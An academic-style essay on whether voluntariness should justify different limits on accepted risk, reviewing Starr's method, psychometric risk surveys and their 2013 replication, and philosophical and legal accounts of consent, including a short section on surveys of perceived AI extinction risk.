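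A balance that is good on average may also be bad for particular people. If the four deaths a year from Starr's power station all occurred among 100,000 people living downwind, those people would face a yearly risk of 40 in a million and everyone else would face none. The station would still occupy the same place on Starr's graph.

Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, proposed that a technology's risk is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. He contrasted this criterion with cost-benefit analysis, which often approves a project if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Taken literally, the criterion would let one person who stood to lose block almost any technology, and Fischhoff allowed for compromises to make it workable, but it is still a sound objection to relying on averages.

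He also argued that people accept courses of action, each with its own advantages, rather than levels of risk. A driver may take an extra risk to overtake a slow car, then delay the drive home until well after the bars have closed to avoid drunk drivers. Both decisions can be sensible, but they do not reveal a fixed level of risk that the driver finds acceptable.

The point applies equally to involuntary risk. Fischhoff compares two people who live beside the same plant: a middle-aged worker who chose the house because it was cheap and close to his job, and a child whose parents could not afford to leave when the plant arrived. A single limit for everyone at the plant's boundary treats them identically, as does an average over the neighbourhood.

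### Separating voluntariness from everything else

Even with perfect accident data, Starr's comparison would not isolate the effect of voluntariness, because skiing and electric power differ in other ways too. Skiers can reduce their risk by slowing down, skiing accidents usually kill one person at a time, and everybody understands how they happen. A factor of 1,000 between voluntary and involuntary activities might therefore combine several preferences. If people accepted ten times more risk when they chose it, ten times more when they could control it and ten times more when it was familiar, these factors would multiply to 1,000, but voluntariness would account for only a factor of ten.

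Litai (1980) tried to deal with this in his doctoral thesis, *A risk comparison methodology for the assessment of acceptable risk*. He used insurance data to estimate conversion factors, each of which translates a risk of one type into an equivalent risk of another. A regulator could then compare two hazards by adjusting for each difference between them, with voluntariness as one adjustment among several.

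This is an improvement on a graph with seven usable points, and it makes the assumptions easier to see. Multiplying the factors is valid only if each has the same effect whatever the others are, so that choice, for example, matters as much for a familiar danger as for a strange one. Separating the factors also requires enough cases in which the features don't all occur together. Three features give eight combinations, and some are scarce. Activities that people choose are usually ones they can also control, at least in part, so a factor for choice may include some of the effect of control.

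More fundamentally, insurance data still record only what happened. They do not show whether people understood the danger or had a safer option, and they include both fair and unfair outcomes. If the voluntariness factor changes with the benefit, as it does on Otway and Cohen's curves, a single conversion factor would be wrong for most activities, however much data the insurers had.

### The difference that remains

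None of these critics denied that people care whether they have a choice. Otway and Cohen thought that personal control and the possibility of avoiding a risk probably played an important part in whether people accepted it. They also thought that the benefits and costs people perceived in an activity were clearly related, and rejected only the claim that a simple formula could describe the relation.

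The difference in hourly death rates between skiing and electricity is also real, but it may have little to do with choice. Insulating a wire costs little and takes nothing away from the person who uses it, whereas the only way to make a ski slope really safe is to flatten it. If one activity can be made safe at little expense and the other only by destroying it, their death rates will differ widely even among people who do not care who chose the risk.

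That leaves voluntariness as a consideration without an agreed weight. The US Environmental Protection Agency was already treating it that way in 1988, when it reviewed the risk standards of government bodies and independent institutions. Fischhoff reports that the agency found no fixed level of risk that was acceptable in every case. It listed whether exposure was voluntary as one relevant factor, along with others such as whether the harm was reversible and whether the people exposed were compensated.

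Slovic and colleagues suggested using surveys to measure the weight people give to voluntariness, rather than inferring it from deaths and spending. Researchers could ask people how risky and how beneficial they thought various activities were, and how risky they would want each to be. Plotting the answers on a graph like Starr's would show whether people made the same distinction between voluntary and involuntary risks when asked to state their preferences.

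## What surveys show about voluntariness and accepted risk

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues published a survey of this kind, "How Safe Is Safe Enough?" Their 76 respondents, all in Oregon, were members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, or members' husbands. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the survey with the same list of hazards and nearly the same instructions, so their paper shows how the method worked.

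### How the survey measured accepted risk

The list had 30 activities and technologies, including skiing, smoking, hunting, police work, vaccinations, pesticides and nuclear power. Some participants judged only the risks and others only the benefits. The risk group considered the chance of dying from each item. They gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an item that seemed twice as risky got a 20. The benefit group scored the items in the same way, considering benefits such as jobs, income, enjoyment and health.

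Everyone then said whether the present risk of each item was acceptable, too high, or lower than it needed to be. The instructions described an acceptable level as "good enough", meaning that more safety would not be worth the cost or the restrictions. Anyone who thought a risk too high wrote down how many times safer the item would have to be, and anyone who thought it could be riskier wrote down how many times riskier. The researchers then calculated the accepted risk:

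A = R / F

The accepted risk is R divided by F, where R is the average judged risk. F is the "times safer" answer, 1 if the risk was acceptable, or 1 divided by the "times riskier" answer. An item with a judged risk of 40 that should be four times safer has an accepted risk of 10. If the same item could be twice as risky, F is 1/2 and the accepted risk is 80.

The researchers averaged F across participants with a geometric mean, which limits the effect of extreme answers. If nine people find a risk acceptable and the tenth wants it 1,000 times lower, the ordinary average of F is about 101, but the geometric mean is about 2.

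Finally, participants rated every item on nine seven-point scales. One measured how voluntarily people faced the risk. Four others measured whether death came at once or later, how well the people exposed knew the risk, how well scientists knew it, and whether skill or care could prevent an accident. The remaining four measured whether the risk was new, whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people dreaded it, and how likely an accident was to be fatal.

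In 1978, respondents judged that an item should be safer in half of their answers, that its risk was acceptable in 40%, and that it could be riskier in 10%. This is a problem for Starr's method, which treats existing levels of risk as acceptable. But the researchers described the League as a generally liberal and environmentally minded group, and other Americans might have been more satisfied with existing risks.

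Starr's claim about benefits had more support. Accepted risk rose with judged benefit, with a correlation of 0.42 in the group that had judged risks and 0.31 in the group that had judged benefits. Squared, these correlations mean that judged benefit accounts for 18% and 10% of the variation in accepted risk. People seem to tolerate more danger from things they find useful, but the relation is far too weak to support a law in which accepted risk rises with the cube of benefit.

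Voluntariness turned out to be less special than Starr had thought. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reviewed this survey and several later ones and concluded that familiarity, control, knowledge, fairness and catastrophic potential also seemed to affect how much risk people would accept for a given benefit.

The size of the gap is hard to compare with Starr's, because Starr counted deaths per hour of exposure, whereas the survey's participants judged the risk to society as a whole. In 2013 they rated the risk of electric power at 33 and of skiing at 29, although Starr had found skiing about 1,600 times as dangerous per hour. Both results can be right, because all 200 million Americans were exposed to electricity all the time, and on Starr's figures it killed some 800 of them a year.

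The ratings also covered a narrow range. In 1978 the highest average risk rating was 250, only 25 times the rating for the least risky item. People tend to understate large ratios, as the students did when they compared deaths from disease with deaths from accidents. A 1,000-fold difference in accepted deaths could therefore show up as a much smaller difference in the ratings.

### Why voluntariness is hard to isolate

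Involuntary risks also tend to be uncontrollable and unfamiliar, in surveys as well as in accident records, and nuclear power is an extreme case. *Rating the Risks* reports how League members, students, Active Club members and experts rated the same 30 items. All four groups put nuclear power at or near the bad end of the scales, judging its risks to be involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic, dreaded and fatal.

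Across the whole list, people typically thought that the risks they ran voluntarily were also well known and controllable. The researchers did not need voluntariness to predict the League members' and students' judgments of risk almost perfectly. They could do so from dread, the likelihood that an accident would be fatal, and the number of deaths each group expected in a normal year and in a disastrous one.

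For nuclear power, the deaths people expected in a disastrous year probably mattered most. More than a quarter of respondents thought that 100,000 or more people would die in such a year. The Reactor Safety Study, an official American assessment, had estimated 3,300 immediate deaths from the worst credible accident. People who expected 100,000 deaths had a good reason, unrelated to consent, to want stricter limits.

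The researchers used factor analysis to replace scales that rise and fall together with a few combined scores. They needed only two, which psychologists later named unknown risk (high for new and poorly understood dangers) and dread risk (high for deadly ones). In the 1978 data, these two scores account for about 79% of the variation in voluntariness, which leaves only about a fifth for measuring its effect separately from the other scales.

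### Holding the other features constant

In *Facts and Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein raised the possibility that people want stricter standards for involuntary hazards because these are often the ones that could kill many people at once, rather than because they are involuntary.

Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, tested a similar idea on a larger survey that the same psychologists had conducted in 1978 and 1979, in which 175 people rated 90 hazards on 18 characteristics. Gregory and Mendelsohn dropped six hazards, such as terrorism and warfare, that a safety manager could do nothing about. They averaged the ratings for each of the remaining 84 and looked for the characteristics that best predicted dread and perceived risk.

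When voluntariness was considered alone, a hazard that was one standard deviation more involuntary than another had a dread rating 0.39 standard deviations higher and a perceived risk 0.20 higher, although the second result could have been due to chance. The effect fell to −0.03 for dread and −0.01 for perceived risk, both effectively zero, once the analysis also included expected deaths, threat to future generations, immediacy, newness, potential for catastrophe, economic benefit, personal pleasure, and whether the people who ran the risk also got the benefit. It stayed near zero when the scales were recoded more coarsely.

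Gregory and Mendelsohn suggested that voluntariness had been a proxy for variables such as fairness or personal benefit. Pleasure is plausibly another such variable, because people seldom take up a dangerous hobby that they don't enjoy. Items that gave more pleasure got lower ratings for both dread and risk, even though the questionnaire asked about benefits separately. So the risk ratings probably partly reflected whether respondents thought the item was worth having.

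This is the best evidence in these surveys that choice itself matters little, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that dread and perceived risk differ from accepted risk. They are related, since Slovic and colleagues found that people most wanted strict regulation of the hazards they dreaded, but someone can think a risk is small and still refuse to have it imposed on them.

The other weakness is that the analysis held constant how fairly a hazard's risks and benefits are shared. A resident who gets nothing from the chemical works next door objects to that as well as to having had no say. Comparing only equally fair hazards leaves out the first objection. Whether it should be left out depends on whether unfairness is a separate wrong or part of what makes imposing a risk wrong, which no regression can settle.

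Personal pleasure reduced perceived risk much more for technologies than for consumer products and activities, a result that bears on people who don't use the technologies. Gregory and Mendelsohn suggested that people may undervalue the benefits of things they don't use directly, and that they may be wary of things controlled by a third party such as a corporation. Both explanations are guesses, but the second is close to what people usually mean when they complain that nobody asked them.

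An experiment could separate these features better than asking people about a list of real hazards. A researcher could describe a single pesticide, with the same number of deaths and the same benefits, and tell half the participants that gardeners chose to spray it and the other half that a neighbour sprayed it without asking. Any difference in the answers would be due to who chose to spray, though participants might assume that gardeners are more careful with their own health than a neighbour would be.

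### The 2013 replication

Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 people online in August 2013 and excluded eight who had clearly not read the instructions. The remaining 75 were more varied than the League members, though they leaned Democratic. They ranked the items much as people had in 1978, with correlations of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. But they answered that an item should be safer only 26% of the time, compared with half in 1978.

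The same two combined scores appeared again, but voluntariness related to them differently. The table gives the loadings, which are correlations between a scale and a combined score.

| Scale (high end) | Unknown risk, 1978 | Dread risk, 1978 | Unknown risk, 2013 | Dread risk, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Controllable | −0.83 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.88 |
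| Unknown to the people exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Kills many at once | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |

In 1978, involuntary risks were mainly the new and poorly understood ones. By 2013, involuntariness was linked as strongly to dread as to unfamiliarity, and lack of control was linked to dread even more strongly. People may have become more afraid of dangers they could not choose or control. However, Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that both samples were too small for a numerical comparison. Some of the shift may also come from the method, since factor analysis can divide the same pattern of answers between the dread and unfamiliarity scores in more than one way. Together, the two scores still accounted for about 83% of the variation in voluntariness, so it was no easier to separate voluntariness from them than before.

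Unlike Gregory and Mendelsohn, Fox-Glassman and Weber found that voluntariness affected perceived risk even with the other eight scales held constant. Each step towards "involuntary" on the seven-point scale added 10.2 points to the risk rating, which averaged about 35 across items. But their survey had no scales for pleasure, fairness or future generations, so the effect of voluntariness could again have been due to one of these. The estimates are also unstable because the nine scales were closely related and there were only 30 items. In the same calculation, each step towards "controllable" added 14.7 points to the risk rating, which would be strange as a general rule.

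Involuntary items also tended to be more beneficial, by 15.6 points for each step. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that society is more willing to impose a risk when the technology is very useful, as electricity and vaccines are. That makes it hard to compare voluntary and involuntary risks at equal benefit, as the voluntariness factor requires, because most technologies that everyone has to live with are useful, and few sports provide as much benefit as electricity.

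The participants would not have sorted activities as Starr did. His three involuntary activities with a measured benefit were motor vehicles, commercial aviation and electric power. On a scale with a midpoint of 4, where lower ratings meant more voluntary, the participants rated them 3.0, 2.9 and 4.2. If the first two moved to his voluntary curve, only electric power would remain on the involuntary one, and one point is not enough to define a curve.

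Some of the accepted risks in the 2013 results are hard to believe. People who had judged risks apparently wanted skiing to be 12.1 times safer and police work 12.4 times safer, but they found smoking acceptable as it was and wanted almost no change for handguns, which they considered the riskiest item on the list. A few careless participants cannot fully explain this, because the separate group that had judged benefits gave a similar pattern of answers.

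The published table may pair adjustment factors with the wrong activities. That would explain why the link between perceived risk and the wish for more safety, which was strong in 1978, nearly disappeared in 2013. Fox-Glassman and Weber treat this as a real change, and they may be right, but somebody should check the table against the original answers before using its figures for particular activities.

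Even if the factors are in the wrong order, we can still calculate a rough upper limit on how much accepted risk differed between items. Perceived risk ranged from 17 to 77, and the adjustment factors in the same group ranged from 0.7 to 12.4. Dividing the highest risk by the smallest factor gives an accepted risk of 110, and dividing the lowest risk by the largest factor gives 1.4, a ratio of about 80. So no two items on the list could differ in accepted risk by a factor close to 1,000, at least in the units that participants used.

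### Converting the ratings into money

Another way to measure the effect of voluntariness is willingness to pay, the most money that someone would give up for something, such as a small reduction in the chance of dying. If people would pay three times as much to avoid an imposed risk as to avoid an equal risk they had chosen, the voluntariness factor in money would be 3.

The ratings from 2013 give a rough idea of what to expect. In a model that Fox-Glassman and Weber describe, a person's willingness to pay for a risky option is

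W = V − bR

where V is the option's expected value, R its risk and b the person's dislike of risk. The risk therefore lowers the price by bR. Suppose an item is average in every other way. With a voluntariness rating like skiing's, it would have a perceived risk of about 22, and with a rating like nuclear power's about 58. If perceived risk is what counts in R, the involuntary version would lower the price 2.6 times as much. Stretching the estimate across the whole scale, from completely voluntary to completely involuntary, gives a ratio just under 5.

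Thaler and Rosen's figure for an extra 1 in 1,000 risk of death at work is $200 a year. With a factor of 2.6, a man would want about $520 a year for the same risk if he had no choice about it. With Starr's factor of 1,000, he would want $200,000. These sums assume that payment rises in proportion to the risk, and the ratio of 2.6 depends on an estimate that may not measure voluntariness at all. But even a ratio ten times larger would be far below Starr's.

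Asking people to name a price for accepting a risk also means the risk is no longer clearly involuntary, because someone who receives that sum and then bears the risk has made a deal. A better question is what people would pay to reduce a danger that somebody else has already created. But a poor household can offer less than a rich one, however much it resents the danger, and many people would reasonably say that the owner of the plant should pay.

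### Surveys on AI risk

Surveys about AI have mostly asked how likely a catastrophe is, or how much priority to give to preventing one. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave to a questionnaire before and after the talk and discussion. The questionnaire asked how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies went on largely unimpeded.

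The median answer was in the 40–60% range before the event and the 60–80% range afterwards. People who came to a talk with that title were probably more worried than most, and they may have felt some pressure to agree with a campaigner. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares use for comparison, the median among 1,321 AI researchers was 5%, though that survey's question did not specify that companies would be unimpeded.

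Before the event, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed with the same statement. About 40% of the Harvard undergraduates who responded to it in 2024 agreed. Someone who agrees presumably thinks the present risk deserves more effort, but the highest risk they would accept could be 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion.

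The probabilities don't show how much risk the researchers accepted either, and they have no time limit. Spread evenly over a century, the researchers' 5% is about 1 in 2,000 a year, and over ten years it is about 1 in 200 a year. Both are above the upper bound of 1 in 10,000 a year that Starr proposed for nuclear power in 1981. That comparison shows only that many researchers believed the risk was higher than Starr would have allowed, not that they accepted it.

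The 1978 method could fill the gap, but it would need a change. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 50% and says that AI should be 1,000 times safer. Dividing 50% by 1,000 gives an accepted risk of 0.05%. If the person then hears a talk that raises their estimate to 70%, and still says 1,000 times, the accepted risk rises to 0.07%. They would appear to have become more tolerant of extinction after hearing a warning about it. Because estimates of AI risk differ widely and change easily, researchers would do better to ask people directly what yearly chance of catastrophe they would accept, and for what benefit.

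Surveys should ask about voluntariness separately for each group of people exposed to a risk. The instructions for the 1978 scale called for one rating per technology, with a number near the middle if some of its risks were voluntary and others were not. Handguns scored 2.8 in 2013, a single number that covers both owners, who chose the gun, and people shot by someone else, most of whom did not. A score of 4 for AI could likewise mean that everyone had some choice about the risk, or that users had chosen it and non-users had not.

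## What makes exposure to a risk involuntary

Survey participants who rate a risk as involuntary don't have to explain why, and their reasons may differ. They may think that the people exposed don't know about the danger, can't get away from it, or get too little in return. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Bad Deaths* (1997) that the word "involuntary" usually stands for such complaints. He thought that people face few causes of death wholly involuntarily, because most people can avoid most dangers if they know about them and will give up enough. The useful question, in his view, is how much they would have to give up.

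### Information, cost and compensation

Suppose a town's tap water contains a little arsenic. A resident who has never heard of it is exposed involuntarily. Once the water company has sent everyone a letter about it, whether the exposure is voluntary depends on the price of avoiding it. If a filter costs $20, it would be odd to say that a well-off resident who doesn't buy one has no choice. At $500 some households would struggle to buy one, and at $20,000 nearly everyone would keep drinking the water. There is no particular price at which the exposure stops being voluntary. Information also comes in degrees, from a vague warning to a figure for each resident's chance of cancer.

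Compensation is a less suitable test of whether exposure is voluntary, because pay is evidence of a choice only if the person could have turned it down. If the company paid each resident $500 a year, the residents would have less to complain about, but they would still be no better able to avoid the arsenic unless they spent the money on filters. Shrader-Frechette (2001), in *Workplace Pollution*, makes this objection to the economists' theory of hazard pay, which holds that workers trade safety for higher wages.

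Sunstein also noticed that people can mistake their opinions about blame, or about how worthwhile an activity is, for opinions about choice. People readily say that a smoker with lung cancer chose the risk, but hardly anyone says so of a woman who dies giving birth after a planned pregnancy, because people approve of having children. Her choice may well have been freer, since many smokers became addicted as teenagers.

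An experiment by Phillips and Knobe (2009), in *Moral Judgments and Intuitions About Freedom*, supports him indirectly. They told 52 people about a ship's captain who had to throw something heavy overboard in a storm to stop the ship from capsizing. Participants tended to agree that the storm had forced him to do it when he threw cargo, but not when he threw his wife, although the storm was equally dangerous in both versions. *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments* lists similar effects on whether people think someone acted intentionally or caused an outcome. Phillips and Knobe's experiment shows that disapproval can change how free an action looks, but it doesn't show that people judge smokers and mothers this way, because the captain was harming someone else rather than running a risk himself.

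### Forbidding a risk and reducing it

Sunstein treats whether regulators should ban a risk that people have chosen as a separate question from whether they should reduce it. Free choice is a good argument against a ban, because the people who chose the activity presumably benefit from it, but it is a much weaker argument against making the activity safer.

Suppose that 100,000 people go paragliding and ten of them die each year. A ban would save ten lives and deprive everyone else of the sport. If a better buckle cost each pilot $10 a year and prevented half the deaths, it would save five lives for $1 million, or $200,000 per life, and everybody could go on flying. Leaving pilots to decide whether to buy the buckle would be reasonable if they could tell a good one from a bad one, but most of them probably can't.

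An involuntary risk isn't always worth reducing either. If the arsenic killed one resident every thousand years and a new treatment plant cost $50 million, the town could save more lives by spending the money on an ambulance.

### Knowing, consenting, controlling and leaving

People who discuss voluntary risk often conflate four conditions. A person knows of a risk if he has a roughly correct idea of how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. He consents to it if he has agreed to run it, in words or by an act such as buying a ticket. He controls it if he can make the harm less likely by skill or care while he is exposed. He can leave if he can end the exposure without giving up too much. A mountaineer usually meets all four conditions, which may be why people seldom distinguish them.

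In the nineteenth century, English law had to distinguish knowing about a risk from consenting to it. In *Smith v Baker & Sons*, as e-lawresources summarises the case, a workman held a drill while two others hammered it and another crew used a steam crane to swing stones over his head. He complained that the crane work was dangerous but carried on working, and a stone fell on him. His employers argued that he had willingly accepted the risk. According to Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' note on the case, the House of Lords decided in 1891 that continuing to work despite knowing of a danger did not by itself defeat his claim. Whether he had agreed to the risk was a separate question of fact, and the Lords found no evidence that he had.

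Hypothetical consent also doesn't make exposure voluntary. Economists sometimes ask people how much money they would take for a small chance of instant death, and use the answers to set safety standards. Almost everyone accepts a hypothetical million dollars for a one-in-a-million chance. Sagoff (1982), in *On Markets for Risk*, objects that such an answer doesn't commit the person who gave it to an actual risk, let alone anyone else. He points out that nobody at Three Mile Island, the site of an American nuclear accident in 1979, had agreed to let a market decide how safe they should be.

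Sagoff does accept consent given through political representatives. This is harder to apply to individuals, because it would mean that a resident who voted against a new runway, and lost, had consented to the aircraft overhead. The vote may make the decision legitimate, but it doesn't give that resident a choice about the exposure. Bell, Glade and Danscheid, in *Challenges in defining acceptable risk levels*, distinguish active acceptance, where the people affected can influence the decision, from passive acceptance, where they cannot. Fischhoff, in *Risk*, likewise treats taking part in setting policy as a different kind of voluntariness from the kind that separates workers from the public.

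Whether someone can leave depends on what counts as a reasonable alternative. According to NYU's notes on G. A. Cohen's *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom*, Cohen was willing to work with a definition on which people are forced to do something if they have no reasonable or acceptable alternative. Robert Nozick thought that a worker who must take a bad job or starve still chooses voluntarily, provided that everyone who narrowed the worker's options acted voluntarily and within their rights. Nozick's test is awkward for a safety regulator, who would have to settle whether those people had acted within their rights before deciding whether an exposure was voluntary. The definition Cohen used still needs a judgment about what is reasonable, but a regulator can start from facts such as rents, wages and the distance to the next employer.

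### The passenger and the person under the flight path

An aircraft that crashes into a suburb may kill both a passenger and someone asleep in bed. The passenger bought a ticket knowing that aircraft occasionally crash, but not whether a mechanic had missed something that morning. She can give up the trip until the doors close, but she can't leave after that, and she can never do much to prevent a crash. Her lack of control fits Starr's view of commercial flying as involuntary, while her choice to buy a ticket fits the 2013 survey, in which flying was rated fairly voluntary.

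The person in bed knows about the aircraft from hearing them every day, but has no more control than the passenger and would have to move house to get away. Whether that person has consented depends on how they came to live there. Someone who bought the house cheaply because the runway was already there has given some consent, whereas a neighbour who was there before the runway has not. A risk map doesn't show this difference. According to TU Delft's engineering textbook *Safety Standards*, Dutch industrial safety policy treats individual risk as a property of a place, calculated for an average, unprotected person who is always there.

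### Breathing the air in Los Angeles

Residents of Los Angeles know about smog, but few know how it affects their own risk of dying. Someone who moved there for a job in film accepted the smog as part of the move, but a child born there had no choice. Residents can reduce their exposure a little by staying indoors on bad days, but driving less makes almost no difference because the other ten million people in the county keep driving.

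Any adult could leave Los Angeles, and some would give up little by going. A screenwriter who can work anywhere would lose less than a hotel cleaner whose whole family lives nearby. But even if each resident can leave, they can't necessarily all leave together. Cohen gave the example of ten people in a locked room with a key that will let only one of them out. Each is free to take the key, as long as the others don't. If half the city's homeowners tried to sell at once, house prices would collapse and few sellers could afford to live elsewhere. A regulator who looked at one household at a time would therefore overestimate how free the residents are to leave as a group.

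### The astronaut and the poorly paid worker

Two of the Space Shuttle's 135 missions, about 1 in 68, killed their crews. Few ordinary jobs are nearly as dangerous, but an astronaut's exposure to risk is among the most voluntary, because astronauts compete for years to fly, understand the spacecraft and have other careers open to them. Even they may lack important information. In 1986 nobody told the crew of the *Challenger* that engineers had advised against launching in the cold.

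Coal miners can have little choice about the risks they run. Shrader-Frechette writes that in Appalachia, absentee corporations controlled 80% of the land and mineral rights, along with the only jobs, so most residents had to work in the mines or move away. She doubts that generous pay and perfect information would have made the miners' choice even minimally voluntary. She also notes that as people's incomes rise, they become less willing to take extreme risks, except in adventure sports. This suggests that many workers took dangerous jobs because they had no better option.

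Employers don't always inform their workers of risks. Shrader-Frechette quotes Kip Viscusi, an economist who defends hazard pay, as finding that no firms told employees their yearly risk of death. Firms' most common claim was that people are safer at work than at home. That is true of the average job, but not of mining, and people at home include the very old and the very young, who are more likely to die wherever they are. At the Mound nuclear facility in Ohio, a contractor left workers' test samples unanalysed between 1991 and 1994. The results later showed that 15 of 31 workers had been contaminated with actinium-227, a radioactive metal. Those workers could not have consented to the danger, even if they took the job freely, because nobody had measured it.

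Motive doesn't explain the difference, even though the astronaut wants to explore space and the miner needs the money. In *Paying People to Risk Life or Limb*, Hughes (2018) argues that motive matters morally. His test may be right as ethics, but it doesn't measure voluntariness. In one of his examples, a courier drives up a mountain in a storm to deliver truffles to a couple on holiday, for 50% more than the usual fee. The extra money is the only reason to prefer this trip to safer ones, and Hughes thinks it is normally wrong to offer work on such terms. But the courier has plenty of other work, knows about the storm and can refuse, so his choice is about as voluntary as paid work gets. Hughes makes an exception for hazard pay that secures a very great good, such as the worker's survival, so he could allow the same offer to a desperate worker whose choice is much less free.

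### The asteroid

Someone in the path of a large asteroid hasn't agreed to be there, can't steer it and has nowhere to go. This is about as involuntary as exposure can be, but nobody feels wronged by an asteroid. Sagoff suggests a reason when he writes that nature's rules apply to everyone equally, so living under them doesn't put one person under another's control. He thinks people resent technological risks because somebody else decided to impose them.

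Exposure to a risk can be involuntary even when no other person imposes it, and a regulator can act on that basis alone. Bell and colleagues report that Iceland treats avalanches and landslides as involuntary risks and sets stricter limits for that reason, although no person imposes an avalanche on another. Where the yearly risk of death was 3 in 10,000 or more, the authorities had to build defences or resettle people, and they aimed to have nobody living at that level of risk by 2010.

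A natural danger can also come to depend on human decisions. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. A government that could afford to deflect an asteroid, and chose not to, would bear some responsibility for the harm to the people it hit. The danger would then be partly a matter of what it costs to avoid, as Sunstein said of most dangers.

| Person exposed | Knows of the risk | Consents | Has control | Can leave |
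|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline passenger | mostly | yes | no | until the doors close |
| Resident under the flight path | mostly | only if the runway came first | no | by moving house |
| Los Angeles resident | partly | some adults | very little | by moving city |
| Astronaut | mostly | yes | some | until launch |
| Appalachian miner | partly | on paper | some | by leaving the region |
| Person in an asteroid's path | perhaps | no | no | no |

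### What a safety criterion needs

Control is the condition that a test of voluntariness can leave out. If it were necessary, every bus or train passenger's exposure would be involuntary. It isn't sufficient either, since a miner who can lower his risk by checking the roof may still have nowhere else to work. Control matters more to Sunstein's question about reducing risks, because the people who control a risk are the ones who can reduce it. Training helps if the danger depends on the exposed person's skill, as in paragliding, but an airline passenger needs somebody to regulate the airline.

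The other three conditions are all necessary. The workers at Mound lacked knowledge, the man with the drill had not consented, and the miners could not easily leave. A high score on one condition doesn't make up for a low score on another, so it makes more sense for a regulator to use the lowest score than the average. A miner with perfect information, a signed contract and no other employer within a hundred miles would have a high average score, but his exposure would still be largely involuntary.

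These three conditions also define voluntary exposure, but each is a matter of degree, so a yes-or-no label needs a cutoff for each. Even cases that look extreme can be doubtful. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher called suicide a wholly voluntary way to die and incurable disease a wholly involuntary one. Shrader-Frechette replies that a suicide may result from depression caused by a medicine, and that a patient may hasten death from a disease by refusing treatment. With a factor of 1,000 between the limits for the two categories, reclassifying a doubtful case would change its limit 1,000-fold.

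A graded scale reduces the effect of such mistakes. Bell and colleagues describe a four-category Swiss proposal that was not yet in force when they wrote. The proposed range for the yearly risk of death was 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 for "absolutely voluntary" exposure, and about 1 in 33,000 to 1 in 250,000 for involuntary exposure. Misplacing an activity by one category would change the upper end of its range by a factor of five to ten.

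TU Delft describes a Dutch scale that multiplies a baseline risk of 1 in 10,000 a year by a policy factor. The factor is 100 for mountain climbing, 10 for riding a motorcycle, 1 for driving a car, 0.1 for flooding and 0.01 for living near a factory or a filling station that sells liquefied gas. The factor combines voluntariness with benefit. Flooding has a higher factor than living near a factory, although both are involuntary, because people get some benefit from living in the delta. The factors for climbing and motorcycling differ tenfold, although the scale describes both as "voluntary" with a "direct benefit". The numbers come from accident statistics, so they share the weaknesses of Starr's method.

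Any single score also doesn't show what would make an exposure more voluntary. The workers at Mound needed their test results, and the miners needed other jobs. If an airport offered to buy nearby houses at their full value, residents could leave more easily, and the exposure of the adults who stayed would be more voluntary even though the chance of a crash was the same.

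## Whether lack of consent justifies a stricter limit

An airport's offer to buy its neighbours' houses removes part of their complaint, even for those who stay. The usual argument for protecting third parties more strictly than users tries to explain why:

1. People have a claim against others that those others not expose them to serious risks.
2. Someone who consents to a risk gives up that claim.
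3. Third parties have not consented.
4. So exposing a third party to a serious risk takes a stronger justification than exposing a willing user to the same risk.

This conclusion does not set a numerical limit. It supports a stricter limit for third parties only if someone can show that the reasons for exposing a user to a risk of, say, 1 in 10,000 a year are usually too weak to justify exposing a third party to the same risk.

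### Whether people have a claim against risk

According to Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, many philosophers accept that people have a right not to be put at risk as well as a right not to be harmed. Suppose a man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger. The chamber is empty, and the stranger is unharmed and never finds out. A bystander could still have used force to stop the man, and a court could punish him.

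A right against every risk would forbid almost everything, since even making toast has a tiny chance of starting a fire that kills the neighbour. Smith describes two cases in which the obvious solution, a right only against high risks, gives the wrong answer.

In one case, the man picks at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. Each has six chambers, so the chance of killing the stranger is 1 in 600,000. If the threshold for infringing a right is 1 in 500,000, he has infringed none, but he still seems to deserve punishment.

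In the other case, from the philosopher David McCarthy, someone has a toxic chemical to get rid of. If he dumps it in a pond, his one neighbour has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking in a harmful amount. If he dumps it in a river, each of a million people downstream has a 1 in a million chance. If the threshold for a risk to violate someone's rights lies between these two figures, only dumping in the pond violates anyone's rights. But dumping in the river would harm one person on average, a thousand times as many as the pond. A regulator who limited only individual risk with such a threshold would likewise forbid the pond and allow the river, which is a good reason to limit societal risk too.

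Robert Nozick, a defender of natural rights, admits in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that he could not find a principled threshold. He considers setting one for expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. But in the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. If a death counts as a loss of $5 million, a 1 in a billion chance of death has an expected cost of half a cent, about the price of a pin. A threshold low enough to forbid stealing the pin would also forbid imposing that risk, which brings back the problem with the toaster.

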